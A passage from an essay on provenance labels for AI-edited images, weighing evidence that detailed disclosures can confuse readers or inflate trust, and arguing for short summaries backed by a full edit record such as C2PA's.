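The case against detail is that it confuses people or impresses them too much, and some evidence supports each concern. LeeYouk summarises a study in which detailed disclosures about AI in news articles made readers check sources more often but reduced their trust and subscriptions, even though they had said they preferred detail. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* warns that promoters of C2PA have sometimes overstated what it delivers, so policymakers and the public may trust its signals too much. Trattner and colleagues' results make this warning more plausible. If placeholder text about edits can accompany a rise in trust, a forger's detailed panel might raise trust too, though nobody has tested that.

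The record can be more detailed than the display. Software can store the full edit list but show readers only "Photographed on 1 December, small area edited with AI", with the rest one click away. C2PA's four levels work this way. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that provenance works best when people can inspect and challenge its claims, rather than when it is "reduced to a badge". Even if only 4% of a post's million readers open the full list, that is 40,000 people, possibly including a journalist.

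This only partly solves the problem. Nearly everyone will see only the summary, so it will have the same side effects as any other label, and its designers still have to decide which edits to mention. But a company can correct a misleading summary for every existing file by updating its software, as long as the editing program recorded what it changed.
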